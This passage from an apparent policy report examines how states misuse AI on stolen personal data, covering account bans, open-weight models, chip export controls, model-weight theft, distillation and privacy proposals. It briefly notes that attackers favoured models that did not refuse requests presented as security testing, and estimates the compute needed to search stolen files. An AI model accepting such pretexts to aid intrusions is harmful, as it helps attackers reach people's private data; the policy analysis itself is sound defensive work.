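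### Can anyone control the AI that thieves use?

AI companies can ban users who misuse their models. Anthropic banned the group it caught in 2025, and OpenAI has banned several groups of accounts linked to Chinese security agencies. Bans interrupt the misuse, and the investigations behind them have produced some of the best public evidence about how states use AI.

Monitoring requests and closing accounts are much less useful against the misuse of open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can read suspicious requests and refuse them. Once a state has copied the weights to its own machines, the developer sees no requests and has no account to close. Hackers can also run a model on computers they have broken into, as criminals already do to mine cryptocurrency. The computer's owner then pays for the electricity, and the activity appears to come from the owner's IP address.

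ARTEX users are already moving in this direction. ARTEX has no model of its own and can use Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, but the FBI found that most of the attackers' copies that it had information about ran on Chinese models, mainly cheap ones from DeepSeek. Those models were popular partly because they did not appear to refuse requests presented as security testing. If American companies banned every ARTEX user, most of those users would be unaffected.

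American export controls limit China's access to the most advanced AI chips. Whether they restrict the use of stolen data depends on how much computing the work takes. Linking records takes little computing. Joining the two large files in the earlier example needed 120 billion comparisons, which one ordinary processor core could finish in about 33 hours at a million per second.

Reading the files with a language model takes more. A common approximation is:

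operations to run a model = 2 × weights × tokens read

operations to train a model = 6 × weights × training tokens

Suppose a service has 150 million files of 2,000 tokens each and a small open-weight model with 8 billion weights. Reading all the files would take about 4.8 × 10²¹ operations. A good gaming card doing 50 trillion useful operations a second would need about three years, and 100 such cards would need 11 days. Summarizing each file would add time because models write more slowly than they read, but even if the whole job took ten times as long, 100 cards would finish in under four months. Training the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, took about 7,600 times as many operations as reading the files would.

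Chip controls can therefore slow the development of new models and may limit how many AI agents a state can run at once, but they can't stop a state from searching files it has already stolen. Smuggling also weakens the controls. Lohn told the Commission that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, and that the US agency responsible for stopping this was short of money. He thought it might be worth requiring chips to report their location, although smugglers could find ways around the requirement and it would burden American chip designers.

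Developers can also delay or restrict the release of a dangerous model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is very good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Lohn estimated that Chinese models were usually about half a year behind the American leaders, which gives a rough idea of how long a restricted release can give defenders to fix flaws. The delay does not help people whose files have already been stolen, because the models that thieves need to search those files are free.

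Withdrawing a tool after its release achieves even less. The developer of ARTEX took down the original code on 8 October 2026. According to ThreatRoundup, by late November a search had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and about 90% of them first appeared after the takedown. Not all of the panels belonged to attackers, since security researchers use the software too.

Congress has also become concerned about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that this use is already widespread because the models are cheap and good, and that much of it is hard to track. The committee recommended building an American alternative. That could reduce dependence on China, but if the alternative is also open-weight, Chinese intelligence could download it too.

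### Three kinds of theft

Politicians often discuss stolen personal data, stolen models and distillation together because China is the suspect in each case. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which usually requires no break-in.

| | Personal data | Model weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | The people in the files | The developer, and anyone attacked with the model | Mainly the developer |
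| What the thief gains | Facts about particular people | A working copy that the developer can't monitor | An imitation, usually weaker |
| What helps most | Keeping less data, dividing databases | Isolating the weights, limiting outgoing data | Checking customers, limiting use, sharing warnings |
| US law | Hacking is a crime | Hacking is a crime | Unclear |

Model weights and chatbot conversations differ in ways that affect how a defender should spend money. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, and half a copy is nearly worthless. If the system holding it could send out only one gigabyte a day, a thief would need almost three years to copy the model, and by then it would be obsolete. Someone who types 2,000 words a day to a chatbot produces only about four megabytes in a year. The same limit would therefore let a thief take a year of conversations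 from about 250 people every day, and each person's file would be useful without the others.

Distillation is the hardest of the three to prohibit. Lohn said it was uncertain whether the laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage cover it, since the user sends ordinary requests and receives ordinary answers. A Senate bill introduced in April 2026, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would address this, though he doubted it was strong enough. Developers could detect more distillation by comparing suspicious accounts with one another. None of this would protect people whose medical records have been stolen. Preventing such theft would hardly affect distillation, because medical records add little to a general model's training.

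A state that stole the weights of the best American model could run it on stolen personal data without risking a ban. For searching and summarising the data, the advantage over a free Chinese model would probably be small. The advantage could be larger for new intrusions, because a model that finds previously unknown flaws would help the state break into more databases.

### The main proposals and their costs

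The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report on 18 November 2026. It marked ten of its 30 recommendations as priorities, and Radio Free Asia described AI, chips and data security as the main subjects. The recommendations include the restrictions on data brokers mentioned earlier. These would make it harder for China to buy data to fill gaps in stolen files, which is already an aim of the Data Security Program. They would also impose costs on brokers' lawful customers, such as banks that use the data to check identities.

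A general privacy law could instead limit what companies collect, which would help against both buyers and thieves. The United States has no such federal law. An attempt in 2024 failed, partly because Congress could not agree on whether it should override stricter state laws. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation gave the Italian and German authorities a legal basis for acting against DeepSeek. But Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the regulation had driven about a third of apps from Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps presumably made their money from users' data, so counting them all overstates the loss to the public.

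Lohn favours mandatory security standards for AI developers. He called the existing requirements in California and New York generic and wanted a specific federal standard. California's law applies its strictest duties to developers that use very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million, so the companies subject to those duties can afford the work. He suggested that, if Congress did not act, CISA might be able to issue binding directives, as another agency has done for pipelines and railways. CISA would first need more staff, because it has lost many to layoffs.

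Companies of that size could bear the cost. But a threshold based on computing power and revenue is better suited to preventing the theft of model weights than the theft of chats. A start-up that stores ten million people's conversations and rents its model from another company would fall below it. To protect users, the threshold should also depend on how many people's data a company holds.

Lohn went further and proposed that Congress demand proof of good security before it gives AI companies help with energy, construction or finance. This would be easier to enforce than a fine after a theft, but outside inspectors would need access to systems that companies prefer to keep secret. Outsiders can establish little without that access, as the dispute over RAND's ratings shows.

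Civil-liberties groups object that governments which warn about Chinese data collection also pool and buy data on their own citizens. In 2023 the US intelligence agencies declassified a report that acknowledged how much personal data they bought commercially and warned that it could be used for blackmail or stalking if it fell into the wrong hands. The breach of the analysis system used by the CIA makes that warning more concrete. Such systems can include vendor data that is "highly revealing" when combined with other data, according to The New York Times, as relayed by Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026). Nobody has said whether the hackers reached any vendor data in this breach.

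Agencies create the same danger when they merge their own files. A March 2025 executive order told US agencies to share more data with one another to find waste and fraud. That August Charles Borges, then chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, alleged that officials had copied records on more than 300 million people to a poorly protected cloud system. The agency said the data was secure and that it knew of no breach. Merging files can help catch people who claim a benefit twice, but it also saves anyone who breaks in the work of linking the records.

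A second civil-liberties concern is that measures against Chinese espionage will fall on people of Chinese descent. At a House hearing in June 2026, some witnesses warned against broad anti-China measures, as Magnier reported in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (2026). The Justice Department ended an earlier program against Chinese espionage, the China Initiative, in 2022, after several prosecutions of academics collapsed and critics said it encouraged suspicion of Chinese-American researchers. Lohn also pointed out that policies that make foreign researchers unwelcome help China recruit them.

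In April 2024 the House passed a bill that would have required police and intelligence agencies to get a court order before obtaining many kinds of personal data from brokers. The Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration opposed the bill, arguing that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy data that American agencies could not. That argument is weaker now that American law bars brokers from selling such data to China and Russia. Under such a law, agencies would still lose a quick source of leads, and investigators would have to explain to a judge why they needed each set of records.
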